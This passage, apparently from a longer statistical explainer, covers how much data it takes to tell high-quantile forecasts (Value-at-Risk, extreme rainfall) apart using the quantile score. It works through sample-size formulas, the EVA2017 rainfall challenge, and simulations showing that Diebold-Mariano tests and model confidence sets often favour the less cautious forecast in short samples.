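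The researchers report that the true quantile was among the worst performers. At the 0.99 level for losses, in the series with normally distributed price changes, it ranked seventh, sixth and fourth out of eight, depending on how many price changes per day the methods used. In the heavy-tailed series with 39 price changes a day, an older method had the best score even though its errors were more than twice those of any competitor.

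This happens because each method estimates the quantile from the same price changes that add up to the day's return, so an estimate can move towards the outcome it will be scored against. A method that reported the return itself would score zero, the lowest possible score. The true quantile doesn't move with the day's return, so it can't score lower in this way.

The quantile score's consistency assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome, so this result isn't evidence against using the score to evaluate genuine forecasts. More data wouldn't change the result, because an estimate that uses the outcome would keep its advantage over ten years (about 2,500 days) or any other number of years.

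Gatta and colleagues therefore used the daily estimates to forecast the next day's VaR and scored those forecasts instead. They used real prices of US bank and technology stocks. With 39 price changes a day, the older method now had the worst scores at the 0.99 level in both groups of stocks.

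## How many observations does it take to separate two methods?

When the forecasts are genuine, more data does help, because the true quantile scores better on average than any other forecast, and chance matters less as observations accumulate. The number of observations needed to separate two methods follows from the mean and variance of the difference in their scores.

### The mean and variance of the score difference

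Suppose one forecaster reports the true quantile Q and a rival reports Q + Δ, with Δ positive. On a single observation, the rival's score minus the true quantile's is

D = (1 − τ)Δ − W.

Here W is the part of the gap between the two forecasts that lies below the outcome y. It is zero if y is at or below Q, y − Q if y falls in the gap, and Δ if y is above both forecasts.

The mean of D is the excess score, which for small errors is approximately

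½(1 − τ)hΔ².

The first term of D is constant, so all the variance comes from W. An outcome exceeds Q with probability 1 − τ, and if the gap is narrow, nearly all outcomes that exceed Q are above the rival's forecast as well. W is then either zero or Δ, like a bet that pays Δ with probability 1 − τ, and its variance is approximately

τ(1 − τ)Δ².

At high levels τ is close to one, so we can drop it as a factor and write (1 − τ)Δ². The same approximations hold for a rival forecast that is too low by Δ.

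The standard deviation of the score difference is proportional to the error, while its mean is proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error therefore halves the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so an evaluator needs four times as many observations to detect the error.

W can never exceed Δ, which limits how much noise heavy tails can add to the score difference. This limit holds only if the evaluator scores both methods on the same days. For an exponential outcome and a forecast 0.5 too high at level 0.99, scoring the methods on separate sets of days would require about 17 times as many days for each method.

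### The sample-size formula

A two-sided test at the 5% significance level rejects equality when the mean score difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reject 80% of the time (80% power), the expected difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Call this number z, so that z² is 7.85. For n independent observations, the standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by the square root of n. Setting the mean of D equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives

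n ≈ 4z² / [(1 − τ)(hΔ)²].

Multiplying by 1 − τ gives the expected number of exceedances of the true quantile:

n(1 − τ) ≈ 4z² / (hΔ)².

The level now appears only through the hazard h. An evaluator needs a certain number of tail events, and the level determines how long it takes to collect them. The product hΔ is roughly the relative error in the exceedance probability. If hΔ is 0.1, outcomes exceed the forecast about 10% more or less often than they should, and detecting the error takes about 3,100 expected exceedances.

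For the exponential distribution with mean 1, h is 1 at every level. Detecting an error of 0.5 therefore takes about 125 expected exceedances. For a forecast that is 0.5 too high, the exact mean and variance give roughly 1,100 observations at level 0.9, 12,400 at 0.99 and 125,000 at 0.999. At 250 trading days a year, 12,400 observations take about 50 years to collect. An engineer working with annual maxima would need 12,400 years of data from one station, or 50 years from each of about 250 independent stations.

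The table gives exact means and variances for errors of other sizes at level 0.99, again for the exponential distribution.

| Forecast error | Actual exceedance rate | Expected exceedances of the true quantile | Observations | Years of trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too low | 2.72% | 21 | 2,100 | 9 |
| 0.5 too low | 1.65% | 104 | 10,400 | 42 |
| 0.25 too low | 1.28% | 456 | 45,600 | 182 |
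| 0.25 too high | 0.78% | 497 | 49,700 | 199 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.61% | 124 | 12,400 | 49 |
| 1 too high | 0.37% | 30 | 3,000 | 12 |

Forecasts that are too low take somewhat less data to detect because their expected penalty is larger. The rows with only 20 or 30 exceedances are rough estimates because the calculation uses only the mean and variance of the total score difference, whose distribution is very skewed with so few exceedances.

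An evaluator may only want the better forecast to rank first, which is a less demanding standard than statistical significance. Against the forecast that is 0.5 too high, the true quantile has a 90% chance of ranking first after about 26 expected exceedances and a 95% chance after about 43. At level 0.99, those counts still require about 10 and 17 years of trading days.

Detecting the same relative error takes more exceedances when the tail is heavier. In a Pareto tail, the tail index ξ is 1/a, where a is the exponent used earlier, and the hazard at the quantile is 1/(ξQ). If a forecast is off by 10%, Δ is 0.1Q and hΔ is 0.1/ξ at any level. With ξ = 0.25, hΔ is 0.4 and the formula gives about 196 exceedances. Exact means and variances at level 0.99 give 206 for a forecast 10% too high and 156 for one 10% too low. With 250 outcomes a year, 196 exceedances at level 0.99 take about 78 years.

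The figure is similar for an error that a bank could plausibly make. In Bauer's example of a $1,000,000 portfolio, the normal model put the 0.99 VaR 12% too low. Given the mean and variance of the score difference, computed from the two return distributions, a test would need about 16,000 trading days, or 65 years, to reach 80% power. This assumes that days are independent and that the return distribution never changes.

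The errors of most real forecasts vary from day to day. If the hazard stays about the same, the mean of Δ² replaces Δ² in both the mean and the variance, so the formula holds with the root mean squared error in place of Δ.

### Two imperfect forecasts

Nobody knows the true quantile in practice, so an evaluator compares two imperfect methods. Let their errors be Δ₁ and Δ₂, positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low. The expected score difference is the difference between the two excess scores:

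½(1 − τ)h(Δ₁² − Δ₂²).

The variance depends on the gap between the forecasts and is approximately (1 − τ)(Δ₁ − Δ₂)². When the squared mean is divided by the variance, the factor Δ₁ − Δ₂ cancels, which leaves

n(1 − τ) ≈ 4z² / [h(Δ₁ + Δ₂)]².

So Δ₁ + Δ₂ replaces Δ. This sum is twice the distance from the true quantile to the midpoint between the forecasts, and the distance between the forecasts doesn't matter. That's because, under the counting rule for constant forecasts, the expected weighted count of exceedances is close to n(1 − τ) when the midpoint is close to the true quantile, so either forecast can get the better score.

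In the exponential example at level 0.99, telling a forecast that is 0.5 too high from one that is 0.4 too high takes about 37 expected exceedances, less than a third of the 124 needed to tell the higher forecast from the true quantile. The two forecasts are close together, but both are clearly too high, so the lower one scores better in nearly any long sample.

If one forecast is 0.5 above the true quantile and the other is 0.5 below, the errors sum to zero and the formula gives an infinite sample size. The exact excess scores differ slightly, because an exponential density slopes downwards, so the forecasts can in principle be separated. Doing so takes about 3,800 expected exceedances, or 1,500 years of trading days. Yet outcomes exceed the lower forecast 2.7 times as often as the higher one, and a bank would care a great deal which one it used. A score difference near zero therefore doesn't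 show that two forecasts are similar, since they may be wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

Methods with no constant bias are also hard to separate. Suppose two methods have independent errors that average zero, with root mean squared errors of 0.5 and 0.4. Most developers would consider that 20% reduction a real improvement. With a hazard of 1, the same approximations imply that separating the methods takes about 1,600 expected exceedances, or more than 600 years of trading days. Most of the noise comes from days on which the two forecasts differ, regardless of which one is closer to the true quantile.

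### Observations that move together

All these numbers assume independent score differences. If each score difference tends to resemble its predecessors, n observations contain less information than n independent ones. The effective sample size is approximately

n / [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)],

where ρ₁ is the correlation between score differences one period apart, ρ₂ the correlation two periods apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.2 and the later correlations are 0.04, 0.008 and so on, the denominator is 1.5. The 12,400 trading days then become 18,600, or about 74 years.

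Forecasts of overlapping periods lose much more. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested whether disagreement within the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee helps forecast economic growth. Their index measures disagreement that appears in the minutes of the committee's meetings but not in its votes. "Growth-at-risk" studies like this one forecast several quantiles of future growth because central banks worry most about the lower ones. Ortiz and Rodrigo scored forecasts at 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, for 70 quarterly targets from late 2008 to early 2026.

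Each target is the average growth rate over four quarters, so neighbouring targets share three quarters. If quarterly growth rates were independent, targets one, two and three quarters apart would have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With those correlations, the formula divides 70 by 4, giving an effective sample of 17.5. Ortiz and Rodrigo put the effective sample at about twenty independent observations. They allowed for the overlap when estimating standard errors and checked the results by resampling the targets in blocks of four.

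Adding the disagreement index to a model with 123 public economic series lowered the total quantile score by 4.1%. The mean score difference was 0.0253, with a standard error of 0.0098, so even a small effective sample was enough to detect the gain. Most of the gain came from the middle of the distribution, where the score fell by 5.6%. Over the five lowest levels, 0.05 to 0.25, the mean difference was 0.0002, with a 95% interval from about −0.023 to 0.023. When the model also included an index of financial conditions, the disagreement index improved the score at the lower levels by 4.5%, but this gain came from levels 0.20 and 0.25 rather than 0.05.

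The study provides little information about the tail, though it is informative about the centre. With twenty independent targets, about ten outcomes should fall on each side of a median forecast, but only one should fall below a 0.05 quantile. The lack of a gain at 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that disagreement has no value there. At the 0.01 level, the lower-tail counterpart of 0.99, the expected number of outcomes below the quantile would be 0.2.

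Correlation between places has a similar effect. If an evaluator averages score differences over m stations, and two stations' score differences on the same day have an average correlation of r, the stations count as approximately

m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones, assuming similar variances. With 100 stations and r = 0.2, the result is 4.8. Adding another 900 stations would raise it only to 4.98, since the limit for any number of stations is 1/r, here 5. A hundred stations with 50 annual maxima each would be worth about 240 independent maxima, with 2.4 expected exceedances at level 0.99.

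The correlation in this formula is between score differences, and it can differ a lot from the correlation of rainfall or returns. For constant forecasts, it is close to the correlation between exceedances. A value of 0.2 at level 0.99 means that when one station has an exceedance, another has about a 21% chance of one on the same day, compared with 1% under independence. Local thunderstorms might produce a much lower correlation, and a stock market crash a much higher one. Seven stock indices with an average correlation of 0.4 would count as about two independent ones.

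### Where more tail events can come from

Evaluators can extend the record, add more places or assets, or produce more forecasts for past dates, but each option relies on an assumption to make up for the missing data.

For a longer record to help, one method's average advantage over the other has to stay roughly the same. Otherwise, the long-run average may be a poor guide to which method to use next. The distribution of outcomes can change, because good forecasts follow changes in volatility or climate. But a VaR model that did well in the 1980s may suit today's markets badly. Fifty years of trading days would span several different market periods, and an evaluator who keeps only the recent data loses the sample size the long record was supposed to provide.

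Simulated data provide long records without historical change. *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation* (2025) describes an entry to a forecasting challenge that used 25 series of daily rainfall from four simulation runs of 165 years each. Each run has 60,225 days, enough for about 602 exceedances per series at level 0.99 and 60 at 0.999. The entry treated the four runs as independent and assumed stationarity, meaning that the probability of an event doesn't change over time. Without stationarity, dividing the expected number of events by the number of days wouldn't give the probability for any particular day. Simulations can supply any number of tail events, but they show only how a method performs in the simulated climate.

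Real weather records are shorter than the exponential example requires. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) uses daily rainfall at seven Dutch stations, with 3,256 days per station between 2011 and 2019. At level 0.99, one station should have about 33 exceedances, roughly a quarter of the number required. The seven stations together should have 228. If score differences had an average correlation of 0.2 between stations, the 228 exceedances would be equivalent to about 104 independent ones, still slightly too few.

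Pooling stations to score forecasts requires weaker assumptions than pooling them to fit a distribution. Fitting one distribution to several stations requires assuming that rainfall behaves alike at all of them, perhaps after an adjustment for location. When scores are averaged instead, each station can have its own true quantile, and the true quantiles still have the best expected average score. However, the resulting ranking applies to the network as a whole, so a method can rank first overall while doing badly at a particular station. Sites with large amounts of rain also dominate the average unless the score adjusts for scale.

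Weather agencies can also run today's forecasting model on the weather of past years, producing what are called reforecasts. The forecasts an agency actually issued are less useful because the model changed over the years, and an old version's errors may not resemble those of the new one. *"Dendrology" in Numerical Weather Prediction* (2018) uses nearly 11 years of reforecasts from a NOAA model to predict extreme rainfall two and three days ahead across the contiguous United States. It defines extreme rainfall as a daily amount that a location exceeds on average once a year or once in ten years. In 11 years, a single location should have about eleven events of the first kind and one of the second, so even an archive this long must cover many locations.

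Reforecasts add outcomes only for years with weather observations. Running the model more often on the same dates produces more forecasts but no new outcomes. Using reforecasts also means assuming that the model is about as accurate for the past as it will be in operation, although the observations that set its starting conditions were often sparser in earlier decades.

### The 2017 rainfall challenge

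A contest held for the 2017 Extreme Value Analysis conference in Delft shows how these limits apply to a large real comparison. *Special Issue on the Extreme Value Analysis Conference Challenge* (Wintenberger, 2018), the organiser's account, describes how eight teams predicted high quantiles of daily rainfall at 40 stations in the Netherlands. The teams received data from the end of 1972 to 1995 and predicted quantiles for 1996 to 2016, separately for each station and calendar month.

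The level was 0.998, which Wintenberger derived from the aim of predicting the extreme for a given calendar month over the next 20 years. Twenty Januaries, for example, have about 600 days, and 1 − 1/600 is about 0.998. Over the test period, the 21 calendar years from 1996 to 2016, a correct forecast for one station and one month of the year should therefore be exceeded 1.3 times on average. If days are independent, the probability of no exceedance is about 28%.

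Forty stations and twelve calendar months allow at most 480 such forecasts. With complete records, they would be scored against about 307,000 daily observations, with 614 expected exceedances. If all the observations were independent and the tail were Pareto with ξ = 0.25, a test with 80% power could tell the true quantiles from forecasts that were 6% off everywhere. If the stations' score differences had an average correlation of 0.2, the 40 stations would be equivalent to only 4.5 independent ones, and the smallest detectable error would be about 17%. The real correlation may be lower. Barlow, Rohrbeck and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian spatio-temporal model for precipitation extremes*, plotted the data for pairs of stations and found no clear evidence of dependence between their extremes.

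The contest used the quantile score and had two parts. The first covered only stations with training data, and the second also included stations without any. Each result was a percentage improvement over a benchmark, which for stations with data was the highest rainfall on record for that station and month. Barlow and colleagues' team improved on the benchmark by 59.9% in the first part and 57.7% in the second. In *INLA goes extreme*, Opitz, Huser and colleagues (2018) describe their results as comparable to those of the best-scoring other team.

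Neither statement gives the margin between the teams. A large improvement over this benchmark is also weak evidence about that margin, because the maximum of a short record is a poor estimate of a 0.998 quantile and any sensible model should beat it easily. Separating two sensible models is harder, especially if one's forecasts are slightly too high and the other's slightly too low.

Barlow and colleagues also broke down their results by month. In the first part, the improvement ranged from 33.4% in December to 77.0% in August, and they suggested working on the model for autumn and winter. The breakdown is weak evidence for that suggestion, though it may be good advice. Even with complete records from all 40 stations, one calendar month would have only about 51 expected exceedances, and a single storm can cause several of them. The percentages also depend on how badly the benchmark did in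 each month.

Choosing a model from the training data posed the same problem. Opitz and colleagues had between zero and 8,387 daily observations per station, so they built a model that shares information between neighbouring stations and neighbouring weeks. To choose how much to smooth over space and time, and the threshold above which to model the tail, they tried 500 combinations of settings. They left out one station or one year at a time and scored the predictions for it at level 0.998. The 29,500 model fits took about half a million core-hours on a supercomputer.

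The scores favoured lower thresholds, which leave more observations for fitting the tail. They were much less useful for choosing the amount of smoothing, where the researchers called the results "noisy" and found it difficult to draw general conclusions. The total scores of the five best versions differed by only about 1%, from 1,511.3 to 1,526.8, but their spatial ranges, which control how far information spreads between stations, ran from 25 to 250 kilometres, the lowest and highest values tried. The best of 500 noisy scores is also likely to exaggerate how good that version is.

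The winners used a much simpler model. According to a review of *The MELBS team winning entry for the EVA2017 competition* (2018), the team considered separate parameters for every station and month but decided that would be too many. Instead, it pooled the monthly maxima from all stations, fitted one distribution for each calendar month and fixed the tail index at 0.25. Opitz and colleagues estimated a tail index of 0.34 with their far more elaborate model. They too found almost no difference between stations, and remarked that they could perhaps have left out the spatial part. For a small, flat country, assuming the same rainfall distribution everywhere apparently caused less error than estimating 40 different ones from uneven records, though it might cause much more error in mountains.

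Pooling also requires consistent measurements. Opitz and colleagues removed suspicious records before fitting, including a station with only zeros from 1977 to 1995 and several with constant values in 1977–78. Such errors matter more at the 0.998 quantile than at the median. A few false readings above the forecasts could outweigh years of correct readings, and a long run of false zeros favours the lower forecast every day.

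A later challenge in the same series avoided the noise of exceedances by scoring each estimate against the true quantile. According to the *EVA2023 Challenge Editorial*, an estimate within 1% of the truth incurred no loss. Beyond that margin, each unit too low added 0.9 to the loss and each unit too high added 0.1, because underestimating the quantile would lead to more damage than expected. This rule gives clearly different losses to two estimates on opposite sides of the truth that real outcomes can barely separate. It works only with simulated data, since nobody knows the true quantile of real rainfall.

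## How reliable are significance tests on score differences at 0.99?

The sample-size calculations in the last section assume that the mean score difference divided by its standard error is normally distributed, and that the standard error is known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the same few exceedances as the mean. With only a year or two of daily data, both assumptions can be badly wrong. If the worse forecast is the lower of the two, significant results may favour it more often than they favour the better one. A significant result in favour of the worse forecast is called a wrong-direction rejection, or a type III error.

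### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual test is named after Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. It has five steps:

1. For each observation, subtract one method's score from the other's.
2. Average these score differences.
3. Estimate the variance of the average. If the differences are independent, this is their sample variance divided by n. If they aren't, the evaluator adds the covariances between nearby differences, usually with the Newey-West estimator, which gives less weight to pairs further apart.
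4. Divide the average by the square root of that variance.
5. At the 5% significance level, reject equal expected scores if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The last step relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many observations is approximately normal. Coelho points out that for this to hold in a tail comparison, the sample must contain many exceedances, not just many observations.

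To see what happens when exceedances are few, suppose two constant forecasts at level 0.99 are equally good because outcomes exceed both on 1% of days and never fall between them. By the counting rule, the statistic depends only on the number of exceedances. In the table, positive values favour the lower forecast, and values in the middle columns are fractions of the gap between the forecasts.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Probability | Mean score difference | Estimated standard error | Test statistic |
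|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.010 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1 | 20.5% | 0.006 | 0.0040 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.002 | 0.0056 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.5% | −0.002 | 0.0069 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 6.7% | −0.010 | 0.0089 | −1.13 |
| 8 | 0.3% | −0.022 | 0.0111 | −1.98 |

The true standard error is 0.0063. Samples with few exceedances favour the lower forecast and also underestimate the standard error, which makes the result look more certain. Samples with many exceedances favour the higher forecast but overestimate the standard error, so the test favours it only when there are at least eight exceedances, more than three times the expected number.

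A two-sided 5% test should favour each forecast in 2.5% of samples. Here it favours the lower forecast in 8.1% of samples, if we count an infinite statistic as a rejection, and the higher one in 0.4%. Doubling the sample to 500 days makes the imbalance worse. The test then favours the lower forecast whenever there are two or fewer exceedances, which happens in 12.3% of samples, and favours the higher one in only 0.5%.

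Coelho proves a more general result for forecasts that move with volatility. In large samples, the probability that the test favours the less cautious forecast is at least the probability of no exceedance, whichever forecast is better.

Coelho also proves that no valid test could reject this often when exceedances are very rare. If every outcome above the lower forecast were moved above the higher one as well, and such outcomes had a probability of at least 1%, the higher forecast would be at least as good. Samples without exceedances would not change, however, so a test that rarely makes errors can't often favour the lower forecast based on such samples. With fifty annual maxima and constant forecasts, the lower of which has a true exceedance probability of 1%, the Diebold-Mariano test favours the lower forecast at least 61% of the time. A test that wrongly favours the lower forecast in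 at most 2.5% of samples could favour it here at most 42% of the time.

### Bauer's static simulations

Bauer measured the test's errors in simulations. In the static design, returns have constant volatility and follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance. One forecaster reports the true VaR, and the other reports the VaR of a normal distribution with the same variance. This is the $1,000,000 portfolio example from earlier, in which the normal VaR at level 0.99 is 12% too low. Bauer ran 50,000 simulations with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and counted a rejection towards power only if it favoured the true model.

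At level 0.99, the test's power was 0.9% with 251 observations (one year), 2.3% with 500, 5.4% with 1,000 and 15.2% with 2,500. The corresponding rates of rejection in favour of the worse model were 3.8%, 3.8%, 1.4% and 0.3%. With one year of data, about four in five significant results were therefore in the wrong direction.

The last section estimated that this comparison needs about 16,000 days for 80% power. The same calculation, which uses the exact mean and variance of the score difference, also predicts power in shorter samples. The table compares these predictions with Bauer's results for the normal model and for two forecasters who deliberately report the wrong quantile of the true distribution.

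| Rival forecast | Power | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal VaR at level 0.99 (12% too low) | Predicted | 5.4% | 7.1% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| | Simulated | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| 0.98 quantile reported as 0.99 | Predicted | 8.9% | 13.7% | 23.1% | 49.0% |
| | Simulated | 2.5% | 6.3% | 18.3% | 51.7% |
| 0.995 quantile reported as 0.99 | Predicted | 8.2% | 12.4% | 20.5% | 43.5% |
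| | Simulated | 14.4% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 45.1% |
| Normal VaR at level 0.90 (18% too high) | Predicted | 13.6% | 22.9% | 40.7% | 77.8% |
| | Simulated | 18.2% | 26.0% | 41.5% | 76.8% |

With 2,500 observations, the predictions are close, though still somewhat high for the normal model at 0.99. In short samples, they are far too high for rival forecasts that understate the risk and too low for those that overstate it. The test's bias towards the lower forecast explains both errors. When the rival forecast is too high, this bias favours the true one, so many of the rejections behind the 14.4% in the table would occur even if the two forecasts were equally good.

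The 76.8% at level 0.90 therefore exaggerates the benefit of a less extreme level. An evaluator does see ten times as many exceedances there, but the normal model also makes a larger error, and in the direction that the test penalises more readily. (At level 0.975 the two distributions have almost the same quantile, 1.96 standard deviations, and Bauer leaves that comparison out.)

A forecaster whose reported quantile is exceeded twice as often as it should be allows a fairer comparison of levels. With 251 observations, the power against this forecaster was 2.5% at level 0.99, 10.5% at 0.975, 27.8% at 0.95 and 61.2% at 0.90. With 2,500 observations, it was 52% at 0.99, 91% at 0.975 and practically 100% at 0.95 and 0.90.

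Bauer interprets the wrong quantiles as reports from a bank that understates its risk to increase its profits. A supervisor relying on this test would have little chance of catching a modest understatement. Even a bank that reported its 0.95 quantile as the 0.99 quantile, with five times the proper number of exceedances, would go undetected in 59% of one-year samples.

### Changing volatility

In Bauer's second design, volatility changes from day to day. Returns follow a GARCH-type model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. In the version Bauer used, a loss raises volatility more than an equal gain does. Both forecasters know each day's volatility, but one multiplies it by the correct Student's t quantile and the other by the normal quantile, so the second forecaster's only error is again a VaR that is 12% too low.

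In these 10,000 simulations, Bauer estimated the variance of the mean by bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the observed score differences and measuring how much their averages varied. The results at level 0.99 were worse than in the static design.

| Observations | Significantly favours the true model | Significantly favours the worse model | Share of significant results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
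| 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 95% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 54% |
| 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% | 9% |

With a year of data, a significant result in this comparison was almost certain to be wrong. Correct rejections outnumbered wrong ones only with more than four years of data.

The mechanism is the same as in the table of exceedance counts. If a sample has almost no exceedances, its average score difference has the wrong sign and the differences vary little. To confirm this, Bauer also divided the averages by their correct standard deviation, which is available in a simulation, and found that the estimated variance was often too low in samples with the wrong sign. A bootstrap can't fix this because it redraws days from the sample, so it can't add a large loss that the sample lacks.

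Changing volatility adds to the noise because it gives exceedances unequal weight, as in the earlier example of calm and turbulent days. The expected score difference also grows with volatility, but a short sample may contain very few turbulent days.

Bauer also compares the true model with a rival that has the right distribution but ignores the extra effect of losses on volatility. With 251 observations, the test favoured the true model in 0.7% of samples and the rival in 9.9%. These rates, and those at levels 0.95 and 0.90, are nearly identical to the rates for the normal model. Such close agreement is hard to explain when the two rivals are wrong in such different ways, so the second comparison adds little independent evidence.

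### The model confidence set

Researchers who compare many models often use the model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011. It removes models one at a time until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable:

1. Start with all the candidate models.
2. For each model, compute how much worse its average score is than the average of all the models still in the set, and divide by a bootstrapped standard error.
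3. Test whether the largest of these ratios is bigger than chance would produce if all the remaining models had equal expected scores. The bootstrap supplies the critical value.
4. If it is, eliminate that model and return to step 2. If not, stop and report the models that remain.

At a test level of 0.25, the final set should contain the best model with at least 75% confidence. Bauer chose this lenient level because the pairwise test had so little power at 0.05. The 2,500 simulations for each type of market compared five models. One was the true model, and another had the correct volatility but normal tails. Two left out the extra effect of losses on volatility, one with the correct tails and one with normal tails. The fifth had constant volatility.

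The table gives the elimination rates at level 0.99 in the most heavy-tailed market, where returns have three degrees of freedom.

| Model | 63 days | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 49% | 22% | 15% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Correct volatility, normal tails | 7.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 11% |
| Simpler volatility, correct tails | 49% | 22% | 18% | 15% | 15% |
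| Simpler volatility, normal tails | 26% | 9.2% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 21% |
| Constant volatility | 67% | 59% | 70% | 86% | 99% |

With a year of data, the procedure eliminated the true model ten times as often as the same model with normal tails, even though the normal-tailed model has a worse expected score. It still eliminated the true model more often with 1,000 days of data. The order reversed only with 2,500 days, and even then the procedure kept the normal-tailed model in 89% of samples.

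With 251 or more days of data, the confidence set still met its guarantee, keeping the best model in more than 75% of samples. That guarantee limits how often the procedure eliminates the best model, but it doesn't ensure that the procedure eliminates worse models more often. At this level, an elimination is therefore weak evidence against a model that gives cautious forecasts.

The constant-volatility model was much easier to detect. Its VaR is too high on calm days, so it is penalized on almost all of them even without a rare event, and too low on turbulent days, so it has many exceedances. Its expected score was also by far the worst of the five. A year of data at 0.99 can therefore be enough to detect a model that misses large changes in volatility, even though it isn't enough to distinguish two models by the shape of their tails.

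At level 0.975, the procedure already eliminated the true model less often than the model with normal tails with 251 days of data, in 2.4% of samples compared with 23%. Part of this improvement again comes from the direction of the normal model's error. With three degrees of freedom, the normal quantile at 0.975 is about 7% too high, so the bias towards lower forecasts helps the true model.

Adding five more candidates didn't help separate the models at 0.99. The procedure eliminated the constant-volatility model somewhat less often than before, and each of the other inferior models in fewer than 10% of samples. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts with the Model Confidence Set* (Bauer, 2024), an earlier version of the work, concludes that the procedure may be suitable for narrowing down a set of models, but not for testing whether a new model beats its competitors. The 2025 version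 adds that the procedure isn't appropriate for detecting overly optimistic VaR models at level 0.99.

### Other simulations and real data

To isolate the noise in the scores, Bauer fixed the parameters of all the models instead of estimating them from simulated data. In practice, even a correctly specified model's parameters have to be estimated, which can change its ranking. The simulated returns also imitate financial markets. In the static design they are independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution, and in the other simulations they come from GARCH-type models with parameters typical of US stock indices. The exact rates therefore may not apply to rainfall or electricity demand, but the underlying problem should still occur there because it follows from the score itself.

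Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, recommended that bank regulators supplement their usual checks with "comparative backtests", which compare risk forecasts by a consistent score. According to Bauer, their simulations of short samples also showed high sampling variability, which they attributed mainly to cases where the data used to fit a model didn't resemble the data used to evaluate it. Bauer's static design involves no fitting and still produces wrong-direction rejections, so unrepresentative fitting data can't be the whole explanation. Bauer also notes that Nolde and Ziegel compared the optimal forecast with methods whose parameters had to be estimated, which favours the true model.

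Deng and Qiu (2021) got more encouraging results in *Backtesting expected shortfall and beyond*. According to Bauer's summary, their one-sided test on joint scores for VaR and expected shortfall seldom declared the inferior model superior, and it improved with longer samples and when the level fell from 0.975 to 0.95. The less extreme levels don't fully explain the difference, since Bauer found that tests on joint scores at 0.975 declared the inferior model superior in about 10% of one-year samples. The choice of models probably matters too, because a rival whose forecasts are too high rarely benefits from the bias.

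Coelho looked for the same bias in real data, using the six risk models and seven stock indices described earlier and a joint score for VaR and expected shortfall. At level 0.99, 18% of the tests in 250-day windows were significant, and 80% of the significant results favoured the less cautious model. Over the full period, which had a median of 104 exceedances per pair instead of four, 51% of the significant results favoured the less cautious model.

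Coelho then checked each significant result against the average score difference on all the other days. Results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted that average 21% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those that favoured the more cautious one. The gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19 percentage points, because the windows overlap in time across indices and share the same models. The rate of contradiction is well below the error rates in Bauer's simulations. One likely reason is that some real models were clearly better than others, and not always because they were more cautious.

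### Corrections and replacements

Bauer suggests two remedies but tests neither. The first is to correct the variance estimate for small samples. The second is to use a conditional test of whether information available beforehand, such as current volatility, predicts which method will score better.

The best-known small-sample correction, by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold, changes very little here. *Stablecoins as Dry Powder* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency risk, gives the formula for one-day-ahead forecasts, which multiplies the test statistic by the square root of (n − 1)/n. With 250 observations that factor is 0.998, so a statistic of 2.00 becomes 1.996. The correction also takes critical values from Student's t distribution, but these are almost the same as the normal ones at this sample size.

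Coelho tested this correction and two other methods on pairs of interval forecasts with equal expected scores. A 98% interval runs from the 0.01 quantile to the 0.99 quantile, so its score combines the quantile scores at those two levels. With 250 heavy-tailed observations, the ordinary test favoured the narrower interval in 13.5% of samples instead of the intended 2.5%. The Harvey correction reduced this rate to 13.3%, and a method that estimates the variance from slow movements in the series and uses wider critical values reduced it to 12.0%. Both methods adjust the variance estimate, but the error comes mainly from the skewness of the score differences.

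The third method, the bootstrap-t, reduced the rate to 3.0%. It resamples the observed days and computes the test statistic for each sample, using that sample's own standard error. Some samples contain few exceedances and so produce large statistics in favour of the narrower interval. As a result, a statistic in that direction must be larger to count as significant than it would under the normal distribution. Bauer, by contrast, used the bootstrap only to estimate the variance.

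The bootstrap-t needs some exceedances. In Coelho's smallest design, with about four expected observations outside the narrower interval, its error rate rose to 6.4%, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary test. One year of forecasts at the 0.99 quantile gives only 2.5 expected exceedances, so the bootstrap-t's error rate may be at least as high there. In the stock-index windows, the bootstrap-t lowered the share of significant results that favoured the less cautious model from 80% to 60%. Data from the other days still contradicted 14% of those results, compared with 6% of the remaining significant results.

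Coelho's simulations also suggest how much data the ordinary test needs to be usable. The test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at more than twice the intended rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected observations outside that interval, and in some heavy-tailed designs with up to 63. At level 0.99, it takes ten years of trading days to expect 25 exceedances and about 25 years to expect 63. In designs large enough for about 80% power, the test worked well and never rejected in the wrong direction in 200 runs per design.

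An evaluator who needs a guarantee in samples of any size can use Coelho's confidence sequence, a running interval for the average difference in expected scores. Both forecasts are known before the outcome, so the largest possible score difference on each day is known too. The interval uses this limit, so a quiet period can't make it misleadingly narrow. In the simulations with equal expected scores, the version tuned to the planned sample size erred in at most 0.3% of samples.

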